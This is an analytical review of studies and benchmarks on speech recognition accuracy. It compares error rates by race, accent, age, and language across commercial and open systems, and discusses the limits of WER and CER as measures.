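Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had recorded to study everyday speech. The interviews with 73 Black speakers came from the CORAAL collection and were recorded in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, New York. The interviews with 42 white speakers came from the Voices of California collection and were recorded in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County.

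The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. They matched the two groups' clips by speaker age, speaker sex and clip length, which left 2,141 clips from each group and 19.8 hours of audio in all. Before scoring, they removed fillers and swear words and standardised spellings, turning "gonna" into "going to" and "aks" into "ask".

All five services had a WER nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest rates, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Apple's may have been at a disadvantage because it seemed to transcribe the audio as a live stream. The journal received the paper in October 2019, so the results describe the services at about that time.

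Koenecke and colleagues also averaged the five services' error rates for each clip and treated transcripts as unusable when the average exceeded 50%. By this measure, 23% of clips from Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of clips from white speakers. Unusable transcripts were about fourteen times as common for Black speakers, although their average error rate was less than twice that of white speakers.

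Accuracy also varied a lot among the Black speakers. Men had an average WER of 41% and women 30%, while white men and women were much closer, at 21% and 17%. The place of the interview mattered even more:

| Place | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | 18% | not measured |
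| Humboldt County | 25 white | 15% | not measured |

The last column shows how much speakers use African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety with its own rules of pronunciation and grammar. A linguist listened to 50 clips from each of the first three places, counted the AAVE features and divided by the number of words to get the dialect density. The Princeville sentence "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five features in 13 words, including the dropped "t" in "at" and the "done" that marks a completed action, so its dialect density is 0.38.

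Error rates were higher for speakers who used features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) more often. The Black speakers in Rochester used few of these features, and the services transcribed them about as accurately as they did white speakers in Sacramento. The services therefore seem to have had trouble with AAVE, which many but not all of the Black speakers used. The Rochester sample had only 13 people, too few to show whether the city is typical.

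### Sounds or words?

Speech recognisers of that period generally had two main parts. An acoustic model estimated which words the sounds could be, and a language model estimated which word sequences were likely. Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know which part caused the gap.

They first checked vocabulary, since a system can't write a word it doesn't contain. For each service, they listed every word that appeared in its transcripts, which gives a minimum estimate of its vocabulary. Those lists covered 98–99% of the words each group spoke, so missing words can't explain the gap.

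They then asked whether the Black speakers' sentences were harder to predict. The vendors' own language models were not available, so the researchers used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, and calculated the perplexity of each transcript:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the *i*-th word and P is the probability that the model gives it, based on the preceding words. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting the next word is, on average, about as hard as choosing among 50 equally likely words. GPT-2's average perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers and 55 for the white speakers, and the other two models also had lower perplexities for the Black speakers. The Black speakers' words were therefore a little easier to predict, perhaps because they used fewer different words.

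Some AAVE grammar did make prediction harder. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". But grammatical features were rare. The coded clips averaged 47 words and contained an average of 3.5 pronunciation features but only 0.5 grammatical ones.

The most direct test used identical words. The researchers searched the interviews for phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same sex and about the same age had both said. They found 206. The error rates on these phrases were:

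| Service | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Apple | 28% | 12% |

When Black and white speakers say the same phrases, the average error rate is about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. Both rates are lower than on the full clips, probably because the phrases consist of very common words, but the rate for Black speakers is still about twice as high. Since the wording is the same, the difference must come from pronunciation and rhythm, or perhaps the recording itself. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the acoustic models were at fault, most likely because developers had trained them on too little audio from Black speakers.

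The test shows that sound alone is enough to produce a large gap, which makes more recordings of Black speakers a better remedy for developers than more text. It can't rule out that grammar also plays a part, because a phrase that both groups used word for word is unlikely to contain the grammar that sets AAVE apart.

### Four groups in one region

The Black speakers in the audit lived in the eastern United States and the white speakers in California, so part of the gap could be regional. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. Sixteen people from four ethnic groups read a list of words, each inside the sentence "write ___ today". The Yakama are a Native American people of Washington State, and the study's term Chicanx covers Mexican Americans. The researchers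 ran about four hours of this speech through four commercial services at their default settings in 2022, with these error rates:

| Service | White | African American | Yakama | Chicanx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| **Mean** | **15%** | **20%** | **21%** | **23%** |

Amazon's highest error rate, 13% for Chicanx speakers, was lower than the lowest rate at Apple (14%), Google (16%) or IBM (21%). Error rates differed by 12 to 22 points between the best and worst vendor for any one group, and by 6 to 14 points between the best and worst group at any one vendor. The choice of vendor therefore mattered at least as much as the speaker's group, and a Yakama speaker using Amazon could expect fewer errors than a white speaker using any of the other three.

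Amazon has the smallest gap between groups in percentage points but the largest in relative terms. Its highest error rate for any group, 13%, was nearly twice its lowest, 7%, while at the other vendors the highest was 1.6 to 1.7 times the lowest. People who correct the transcripts or live with the mistakes are affected by the number of errors, and Amazon's service had the lowest error rate in all four groups.

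IBM's service had the same error rate for African American and white speakers, but a 35% error rate for Chicanx speakers. A study that compared only the first two groups, as the Stanford audit did, would have found no gap at IBM.

Sixteen speakers are too few to establish much about four ethnic groups. If three members of a group had error rates of 7% and the fourth had 25%, the group's average would be 11.5%, and nobody could tell whether accent or that one person's voice was responsible. The paper is also inconsistent about group sizes. It describes four speakers per group, but a later table has three African American and five Yakama speakers. The error counts fit the table better, because they imply roughly 8,000 words from the African American speakers and 12,000 from the Yakama speakers, and everyone had the same reading task. The comparison between vendors is more reliable, because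 all four services transcribed the same voices.

Scott and colleagues also looked for particular features of pronunciation behind the errors, such as keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" distinct. They conclude that such vowel differences drive the gap, but their counts don't support this. Apple's service made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers and 1,218 on the white speakers, and only 13 and 10 of those errors, respectively, coincided with the three features the paper tabulates. Since everyone read the same list, the cause is probably still something in the sound, as in the identical-phrase test, but these features explain very little of the gap.

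### Accents of English in 2026

AssemblyAI's comparison of fifteen systems includes read English from speakers with four accents. The table gives the WERs of six of its competitors, which it measured in September 2026 at default settings:

| Service | British | French | Indian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| Microsoft Azure | 6.9% | 10.4% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
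| Amazon Transcribe | 6.5% | 15.4% | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 5.7% | 11.8% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Soniox v5 | 8.2% | 13.3% | 17.4% | 14.9% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 9.3% | 20.3% | 8.2% | 19.8% |

No accent is hard for every service. Amazon's and Deepgram's services made fewer errors on Indian speakers than on British ones, while OpenAI's made about three times as many on Indian speakers. A buyer with mostly Indian customers would rank these six services quite differently from a buyer with mostly French customers.

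Services also differ more on the harder accents. Their error rates for British speakers are within four percentage points of each other, while those for French speakers span twelve. Someone who tested the services only on British speakers would see little difference between them, and might choose the one that gets a fifth of a French speaker's words wrong.

AssemblyAI's report on live transcription breaks its results down further, into twelve groups of callers. Real people voiced scripted calls, and AssemblyAI measured the share of names, addresses, numbers and other details that each system got wrong. These figures are higher than word error rates because such details are hard to recognise. The tests ran from late August to 20 November 2026. A selection of the results follows.

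| Service | General American | African American | British | Spanish accent | Indian accent | Other non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soniox v6 | 14.3% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.7% | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Zoom Scribe | 15.0% | 15.3% | 18.7% | 20.5% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 Live | 16.1% | 18.2% | 18.0% | 22.2% | 21.9% | 24.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Live | 17.8% | 20.7% | 21.5% | 23.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% |
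| Deepgram Nova-3 | 26.2% | 27.0% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 32.9% | 35.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.4% | 29.0% | 31.4% | 36.4% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 30.0% | 31.4% | 34.9% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.2% |

All 26 systems in the full table did worst either on callers with an Indian accent or on the mixed group of other non-native speakers. As in the Pacific Northwest, the choice of service can matter more than the speaker's accent. Soniox's error rate for its worst group, 21.3%, was lower than the rates of Deepgram's Nova-3, Microsoft and OpenAI for any of the twelve groups. Switching from OpenAI's older model to Soniox's would remove more errors for a non-native caller than having a General American accent would.

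### African accents

None of AssemblyAI's four accents is African. The Open ASR Leaderboard began to fill that gap in November with the Egyptian and Nigerian sets that Bezzam announced.

An earlier test covers more of the continent. Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, ran 19 systems on English from more than ten African countries, in recordings that range from clinical notes to parliamentary debates. The researchers work for Intron Health, which has its own speech recognition model, Sahara. Intron trained it on African English and compiled several of the test sets, so Sahara's first place is no surprise. As with AssemblyAI's comparison, the results for the other companies' systems deserve more trust than the vendor's own. The table gives WERs by country:

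| System | Nigeria | Ghana | Kenya | Rwanda | Uganda | South Africa | North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 27% | 27% | 17% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft Azure | 26% | 23% | 18% | 25% | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon Transcribe | 28% | 23% | 18% | 31% | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 40% | 60% | 58% | 16% | 15% | 60% | 22% |
| Intron Sahara | 16% | 16% | 12% | 18% | 12% | 18% | 13% |

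The last row is for Intron's first model. In the paper's country results, five of the seven figures for its successor are identical to figures the paper gives elsewhere for whole test sets, which looks like a copying mistake.

Whisper's error rate was ten points higher for Nigerian speakers than for Kenyans, so "African English", like "American English", is not a single category for a speech recogniser. But the country averages mix different kinds of recording, which can produce gaps unrelated to accent. GPT-4o Transcribe appears to do badly on speakers from Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, and to a lesser degree Nigeria, yet better than Amazon and Microsoft on speakers from Rwanda and Uganda. The parliamentary recordings came from the first four countries, and on these the model's word error rate was 64%, against 18.5% to 28.2% for the other general-purpose cloud services. It had similar trouble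 with AssemblyAI's recordings of meetings. It would therefore be wrong to read the table as a ranking of accents and conclude that the model can't understand Kenyans.

The general-purpose cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had error rates between 60% and 85% on recordings of people reading African names, compared with 24% for Intron's first model. A clinic or bank that looks up customers by name would notice these errors long before a difference of a few points on ordinary sentences.

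### Children

Age makes as large a difference as accent. The company DrivenData assembled a large collection of transcribed English child speech with support from the Gates Foundation and ran an open competition to build models for it. It then retrained the winning approaches and released the result as a model called pasketti-word. On recordings held back from training, DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* gives these word error rates:

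| Age | WER |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | 31% |
| 5–7 | 11% |
| 8–11 | 10% |
| 12 and over | 5% |

These figures come from a model designed for children. DrivenData also tested Whisper's medium-sized model and KidWhisper, a version of that model with extra training on child speech, and both did worse in every age group. None of the three is a commercial service, so the table doesn't show how accurately a vendor's product would transcribe a preschooler's speech.

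Among children, the error rate falls 20 points from age 3–4 to age 5–7, but only another six over the next seven years. An average for "children" would therefore depend mostly on how many preschoolers were in the test. A reading app for eight-year-olds and a language-screening tool for three-year-olds need separate figures.

DrivenData also scored a second model on individual speech sounds, which matters for spotting atypical speech development. Its error rate was 36% at ages 3–4, 32% at ages 5–7, 21% at ages 8–11 and 16% from age 12. An existing model used for comparison did worse at every age, with rates from 66% down to 42%. The second model's largest improvement came between ages 5–7 and 8–11.

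### Do newer systems have smaller gaps?

Metzger and colleagues tested whether differences in accuracy between speakers shrink as systems improve. They ran 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings from four collections, which developers had not used to test those systems. In one collection, everyone reads the same paragraph, which begins "Please call Stella". Others contain short sentences read by non-native students, or recordings of speakers from around Britain and Ireland.

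For each set, the researchers found the accent with the highest average error rate across the 16 systems. They defined the gap as that accent's WER minus the WER for a standard accent, which was mainstream American English in seven of the sets and southern British English in the other. The average gap over the period ranged from 9 points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

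To test whether gaps were closing, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the systems' release dates and their gaps. A correlation of −1 means every new system has a smaller gap than the last, and 0 means there is no trend. The decline was statistically significant in only two of the eight sets. In the British and Irish set, the correlation was −0.75, but the gap widened again with each of the last few releases and ended at about its average for the whole period. In the set where non-native students read sentences, the correlation was −0.60, but even the system that did best for Vietnamese speakers had an error rate 10 points higher for them than for Americans.

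Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, where a later system had a higher error rate than an earlier one. For each accent, they averaged the increases across all such pairs of systems. The table gives these averages in percentage points.

| Recordings | Worst accent | Average setback, worst accent | Average setback, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.3 | 3.9 |
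| Students, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| "Please call Stella" paragraph | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| Britain and Ireland | Irish | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.4 | 2.6 |

The worst accent had the larger average setback in all eight sets, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The largest single setback was the 65-point rise mentioned earlier, for speakers of Nkore, a language of south-western Uganda, on the second list of hearing-test sentences.

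The researchers attribute this to too little testing on varied accents. They found that only 12 of the 61 tests developers reported in these systems' technical papers used recordings chosen to include a variety of accents. Developers always test mainstream American English, so they probably won't release a new model while it does worse on that, but they can release one that does worse on Nkore-accented English because nobody will have measured it.

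That explanation is plausible, but the evidence that gaps have persisted is weaker than it looks, for several reasons.

Most of the 16 systems are not commercial products. Four are versions of a Carnegie Mellon University project to rebuild Whisper from public data, and only one, Google's Chirp 3, is a cloud service. The 65-point setback is the change from OpenAI's Whisper Large v2 to MMS, a model that Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. MMS often misspells English, and in one of the paper's examples it turned "without a doubt" into "wit dou a doubt". It came out later than Whisper but was not an upgrade to it. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing systems from different teams with different aims. The comparison is a fair way to describe the field as a whole, but it can't show that a vendor's customers lost accuracy from one version to the next.

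The gap to the worst of 22 accents is larger than the gap to a typical one. The worst accent will also look worse than it is if some of its speakers happened to have poor microphones. The collection with the hearing-test sentences has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five each on average. A worst-group error rate is still useful for finding out how badly a system can fail.

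Counting only setbacks has a similar effect, because high error rates tend to change by more percentage points in either direction. If a new model raised every error rate by half, Americans might go from 4% to 6% and Nkore speakers from 20% to 30%, setbacks of 2 and 10 points. This measure also leaves out improvements, and accents with high error rates may have gained most from those.

The unscripted student recordings include no native speaker of English, so a sample recorded by one of the researchers represents the standard accent. Any difference in voice or microphone between that researcher and the students therefore counts as part of the accent gap.

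A trend is hard to detect with only 16 systems. The rank correlation has to reach about −0.5 to count as a significant decline, so a gap that was closing slowly and unevenly would probably not meet that threshold. The gap may therefore be closing even in the six sets that showed no significant decline.

The study shows that better average accuracy didn't necessarily narrow the gaps between speakers. Even some of the latest systems had gaps of about 10 points on simple read sentences and about 20 on unscripted speech, though the second figure comes from a single American recording.

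### Commercial services since the audit

Commercial services have clearly become more accurate for the speakers they transcribed poorly in the Stanford audit. Microsoft's 27% error rate on the CORAAL clips was the lowest in that audit. In September 2026, AssemblyAI measured 11.9% for Microsoft on CORAAL and about 7% for the best services. The clips and scoring rules differ, so the size of the improvement is approximate, but 7% is less than half the 15% error rate that the audit's best service had for white Californians.

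This doesn't show that the gap has closed, because AssemblyAI tested no comparable interviews with white speakers. Some of the improvement may also be specific to these recordings, because CORAAL is public and developers have known since at least 2020 that outsiders use it to test speech recognition.

AssemblyAI's live test is closer to a fair comparison because callers in every group read from scripts. African American callers had higher error rates than General American callers on all 26 systems, by 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points, or 2–16% in relative terms. When the Stanford audit compared identical phrases, which also removes differences in wording, African American speakers' error rates were about twice as high. People may read a script in a more standard accent than they would use in an interview, so the gap in ordinary conversation could be wider than AssemblyAI found. Even so, the drop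 in the relative gap since the Stanford audit is large, and AssemblyAI had no obvious reason to make its competitors' gaps look small.

The gap for non-native speakers is much larger. AssemblyAI's 23 competing models in that test made between 7.0 and 16.4 points more errors on the mixed group of other non-native callers than on General American ones. The same table allows a better test of progress than a comparison between Whisper and MMS, because several vendors have both an older and a newer model in it:

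| Vendor and model | General American | Other non-native | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soniox, earlier model | 16.5% | 24.8% | 8.3 |
| Soniox v6 | 14.3% | 21.3% | 7.0 |
| Reson8, earlier model | 19.2% | 32.0% | 12.8 |
| Reson8 Rumble-2 | 14.9% | 23.3% | 8.4 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 15.0% | 25.4% | 10.4 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 Live | 16.1% | 24.9% | 8.8 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 26.2% | 35.1% | 8.9 |
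| Deepgram Flux | 26.0% | 37.6% | 11.6 |

The gap shrank at three of the four vendors. Soniox and Reson8 improved for both groups, but more for the non-native callers. Deepgram's Flux, a newer model for voice agents, had a slightly lower error rate than Nova-3 on General American callers, but a rate 2.5 points higher on non-native callers. A customer who tested only General American callers would have seen a small improvement and missed the increase in errors for non-native callers.

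ElevenLabs' accuracy gap between General American and non-native callers narrowed by 1.6 points, but about two-thirds of that came from its newer model doing worse for General American callers. Accuracy for non-native callers improved by half a point.

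## How much does accuracy vary between languages?

Error rates can differ far more between languages than between accents of one language. On the Open ASR Leaderboard, OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 gets about 4% of words wrong in read Spanish. In a 2026 study of African languages, it got about 63% wrong in Swahili. Whisper's documentation lists both languages as supported.

### Five European languages

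Besides English, the leaderboard ranks systems on German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. Srivastav and colleagues give these word error rates (WERs) as of 27 March 2026. The last column shows how many languages each developer says its system covers.

| System | German | French | Italian | Spanish | Portuguese | Average | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.27% | 3.28% | 2.58% | 2.33% | 2.83% | 2.67% | 90+ |
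| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 2.34% | 3.74% | 3.94% | 2.34% | 3.63% | 3.23% | 99 |
| Cohere Transcribe | 3.84% | 4.05% | 3.44% | 2.81% | 5.60% | 3.83% | 14 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 2.84% | 5.04% | 5.58% | 2.78% | 4.97% | 4.29% | 55 |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2 | 4.55% | 5.34% | 3.75% | 3.44% | 5.18% | 4.39% | 1,676 |
| OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | 4.26% | 6.36% | 4.69% | 3.65% | 4.96% | 4.81% | 99 |

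Each system's error rate in the table varies by at most 2.8 percentage points between languages. All the recordings are of people reading aloud, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy in conversation. The five languages also look easier than English, but the main English ranking includes recordings of meetings and earnings calls. Scribe v2 averages 2.67% here and 5.83% in that ranking, while AssemblyAI measured it at 1.5% on clean English audiobooks.

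Covering more languages can make a model less accurate in English. Version 2 of Nvidia's Parakeet TDT 0.6B handles only English and has a WER of 6.05% in the English ranking. Version 3 handles 25 languages and has a WER of 6.32%. Nvidia's Canary 1B went from four languages to 25, and its English WER rose from 6.50% to 7.15%.

In August 2026 the Open ASR Leaderboard added Hindi, its first language from outside Europe, and a set of Indian English recordings. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, by Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, describes recordings of 4,888 speakers from hundreds of Indian districts, with details such as each speaker's region, age, education and phone. In its Indian English example, models with nearly the same overall error rate have substantially different error rates by region.

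The leaderboard could have covered more languages with existing recordings. *Position: AI Leaderboards Are Underserving the Global South* (2026) argues that good regional tests already exist, such as IndicSUPERB for India, but that global leaderboards are not required to include them. Others have built separate rankings, such as Microsoft's *PazaBench*, which compares 52 models on 39 African languages.

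### Twenty languages spoken in Africa

*AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems on about 80 hours of speech in 20 languages spoken in Africa, including Arabic and French. Nearly half of the speech is doctor–patient messages that native speakers translated into their own language and read aloud. The table gives WERs for the eight of these languages that Whisper's documentation lists as supported.

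| Language | OpenAI Whisper Large v3 | Meta SeamlessM4T v2 | Google Gemini 3.0 Flash | Meta Omnilingual ASR 7B CTC | Intron Sahara v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 9% | 16% | 7% | 33% | 11% |
| Arabic | 30% | 51% | 12% | 23% | 15% |
| Afrikaans | 45% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 35% |
| Swahili | 63% | 16% | 16% | 17% | 12% |
| Yoruba | 94% | 37% | 27% | 32% | 18% |
| Hausa | 95% | – | 31% | 42% | 20% |
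| Shona | 110% | 76% | 71% | 20% | 29% |
| Amharic | 166% | 44% | 58% | 24% | 28% |

Whisper's transcripts are close to useless in the last five languages. The 166% error rate in Amharic means that Whisper inserted at least 66 words for every 100 in the reference transcript.

Swahili doesn't seem to be a hard language for speech recognition, since the other four systems had error rates of 12–17% on the same recordings. Shona is easier than Amharic for one of Meta's models and much harder for the other. A system's training data therefore probably matters more than any feature of the language. When Awobade and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni on about 280 more hours of speech in each of three Nigerian languages, its error rate fell from 199% to 42% in Igbo and from 121% to 71% in Yoruba.

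Several of the researchers, including the lead author, work for Intron, so Sahara's results again deserve less weight than the others. Some of Sahara's results also come from very little speech. In Ga, a language of Ghana, Sahara had an error rate of 11% and three other systems had rates from 75% to 173%. The Ga test is five clips of one speaker, and all four rates are consistent with a total of only 55 words.

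Even with more speech, the error rate depends on the recordings. Whisper's word error rate for Swahili was 42% on FLEURS and 73% on ALFFA, an older Swahili collection.

The study also tested a preview audio version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had error rates above 100% in 14 of the 20 languages. This doesn't mean OpenAI broke a promise, because the researchers counted a language as covered by a chat model such as GPT-4o or Gemini if earlier studies or their own tests showed that the model could converse in it in writing. They found that when asked to transcribe a recording, these models often paraphrase it or answer a question in it.

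### Nine languages in a vendor's test

AssemblyAI's comparison of fifteen systems also covers nine languages other than English. Each figure is the mean of a system's error rates on FLEURS and Common Voice, which both consist of read speech. AssemblyAI told Microsoft's and Cohere's services which language to expect and left the others to detect it. It tested its competitors' systems between April and September 2026 and its own model in November. The Japanese and Chinese figures are character error rates (CERs). Results for a selection of the systems follow, in percent.

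| Language | AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Amazon Transcribe | OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | Microsoft Azure | xAI Grok STT | NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | Deepgram Nova-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 10.9 |
| French | 5.4 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 11.1 | 8.0 | – | 12.5 |
| German | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 10.4 |
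| Italian | 3.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| Portuguese | 5.3 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 13.8 |
| Dutch | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Hindi | 6.9 | 18.9 | 6.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 | 13.0 | – | 28.6 |
| Japanese | 8.3 | 9.3 | 10.9 | 12.1 | 17.1 | 17.9 | – | 86.6 |
| Chinese | 6.7 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 49.9 | – | – |
| **Mean** | 5.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 14.0 | 5.9 | 22.4 |

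AssemblyAI's mean error rate is 1.5 points lower than Scribe v2's, and Hindi alone accounts for about 1.3 of those points. Scribe v2 is very slightly more accurate on the six European languages. On these figures, a company with Spanish and Italian speakers as customers has no reason to prefer AssemblyAI, but one with Hindi speakers has a strong reason to avoid Scribe v2. It might choose Amazon's service, which had the lowest Hindi error rate of any system.

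### One language that sets the mean

Deepgram's Nova-3 has a mean error rate of 22.4% over eight languages. Japanese alone stands at 86.6%, and the other seven languages average 13.2%.

Nova-3's mean CER of 86.6% in Japanese seems to be caused by the language setting rather than the model. In its separate test of live transcription, AssemblyAI told each service which language to expect, and Nova-3 had a CER of 10.7% on FLEURS in both Japanese and Chinese. So the model can transcribe Japanese when a customer specifies the language. The tests differ in other ways, since one used live audio and the other used whole files and added Common Voice. But Common Voice is unlikely to explain the gap, because if Nova-3 had also scored 10.7% on FLEURS in the whole-file test, its CER on Common Voice would have to be about 162% to produce a mean of 86.6%. The recordings were not unusually difficult either,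 as the other services with a result in Japanese had error rates of 8% to 18%.

The most likely explanation is that Nova-3 often mistook Japanese for another language, or that its default mode handles Japanese badly. AssemblyAI publishes no Japanese transcripts that would settle the question. A Tokyo call centre can set the language in advance and should expect an error rate closer to 11%. The 86.6% is a fair warning for an archive that can't do this because it has thousands of unlabelled recordings in many languages.

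Nova-3 would still rank poorly if the setting were corrected. With 10.7% in place of 86.6%, its mean error rate would be 12.9%, higher than that of every other system with complete results except Grok. Its average over the six European languages, 10.6%, is the highest of any system with results in all six.

Nova-3 has no figure for Chinese at all. It fell short of AssemblyAI's 90% threshold for usable transcripts there, so AssemblyAI left the result blank and out of the mean. A service that returns nothing can therefore get a better average than one that returns nonsense. The live test has a different rule, which treats any language with an error rate of 60% or more as unsupported and drops it from the mean. The same Nova-3 transcripts give three different averages:

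| Treatment of Japanese and Chinese | Nova-3's mean |
|---|---|
| Drop both, as the live test's rule would | 13.2% |
| Count Japanese, leave Chinese blank | 22.4% |
| Count Japanese, and count Chinese as 100% wrong | 31.0% |

The last row overstates the problem if the service transcribed some of the Chinese files.

Blanks can also reverse a comparison. Parakeet's mean of 5.9% is lower than Amazon's 6.9%, but Amazon's service had a lower error rate in all five languages where Parakeet has a result. Amazon's mean is higher only because it includes French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. AssemblyAI avoids this problem by listing systems with blanks below the others.

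Its live results show the same effect. Zoom's service has a mean error rate of 5.75% over the eight languages it covers, and one of AssemblyAI's models has 7.35% over 18. On the eight languages that both cover, the AssemblyAI model's mean is 0.15 points lower than Zoom's, which AssemblyAI counts as a tie.

### Why a WER in one language doesn't match a WER in another

Kacprzak and Fraś's example of the year 1984, which is one word in German and six in French, is a special case of a general problem. Languages pack different amounts of meaning into a word. Turkish expresses "in our houses" as the single word *evlerimizde*. Suppose a system gets one letter wrong in each language:

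| Language | Reference | Output | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | in our houses | in our house | 33% | 9% |
| Turkish | evlerimizde | evlerimizden ("from our houses") | 100% | 9% |

The WER is three times as high in Turkish for a mistake of the same size. Finnish and Hungarian also form long words by adding endings, so a Finnish WER of 10% may reflect fewer wrong sounds than an English WER of 10%.

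German joins nouns together. *Krankenversicherungskarte* (health insurance card) is one word, so if a system writes "Krankenversicherungs Karte", the added space counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion.

In other languages, a word can have several acceptable spellings. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) point out that scoring against a single reference penalises normal variation in Indian languages, especially in borrowed English words. Their test, *Voice of India*, is built from unscripted phone conversations and uses a reference that lists every accepted form of each word. The leaderboard's Hindi set does the same, and nine of the ten people who announced that set also worked on *Voice of India*.

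A Hindi sentence in Voice of India's *Benchmark Report*, about colours and sprays that harm the skin, shows how much accepting more than one form of a word can affect the WER. The reference lists alternatives for 17 of the sentence's 37 words. "Use", which the speaker says three times, may appear in Latin letters or in either of two Hindi spellings. With all the listed forms accepted, the system's transcript has no errors. Against a single reference made of the first form listed for each word, it would have five errors, a WER of 14%. If that reference had the English words in Latin letters, the transcript would have nine errors, or 24%.

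Voice of India (2026) notes that this scoring gives the same result every time, while a language model acting as judge may give different results. But people still decide which wordings to accept. For example, the reference for the sentence about skin allows both the singular and the plural of "is", though a strict editor might correct one of them.

### Is the character error rate a better yardstick?

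CER is appealing as a common measure because it works for languages with and without spaces and gives the same result for the one-letter slips in Turkish and English. If the tester ignores spaces, the split German compound adds no errors.

A tester who wants a single multilingual average should at least use one measure throughout. The model card for BuzzASR's Hindi system, a version of Whisper with extra training on Hindi, gives a WER of 39.64% and a CER of 17.06% on the same FLEURS recordings. If AssemblyAI scored Hindi by CER and the error rates fell in the same proportion, Scribe v2's Hindi figure would drop from 18.9% to about 8% and AssemblyAI's from 6.9% to about 3%. AssemblyAI's overall lead would shrink from 1.5 points to about 0.7 with the same transcripts. AssemblyAI follows common practice in mixing the two measures, but the choice of measure doesn't always match the writing system.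 AssemblyAI scores Korean by CER in its live test, although Korean puts spaces between words.

CER isn't fully comparable between languages either, because a character stands for different things. An Italian letter is roughly one sound, but a Chinese character is a syllable and often a whole word, so a 5% CER usually means more damage to the text in Chinese than in Italian. Many Japanese words can also be written in more than one way. "Please" can be 下さい or ください, and if the reference transcript has 下さい and the system outputs ください, that counts as two errors in three characters, a CER of 67%.

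Both measures can miss errors that change the meaning. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* is a husband, *ọkọ́* a hoe and *ọkọ̀* a vehicle, and only the tone distinguishes them. Awobade and colleagues removed such marks before scoring, which makes all three words "oko", so their Yoruba error rates leave out tone mistakes. If a tester keeps the marks, a wrong tone counts as a small error in CER but as a whole wrong word in WER.

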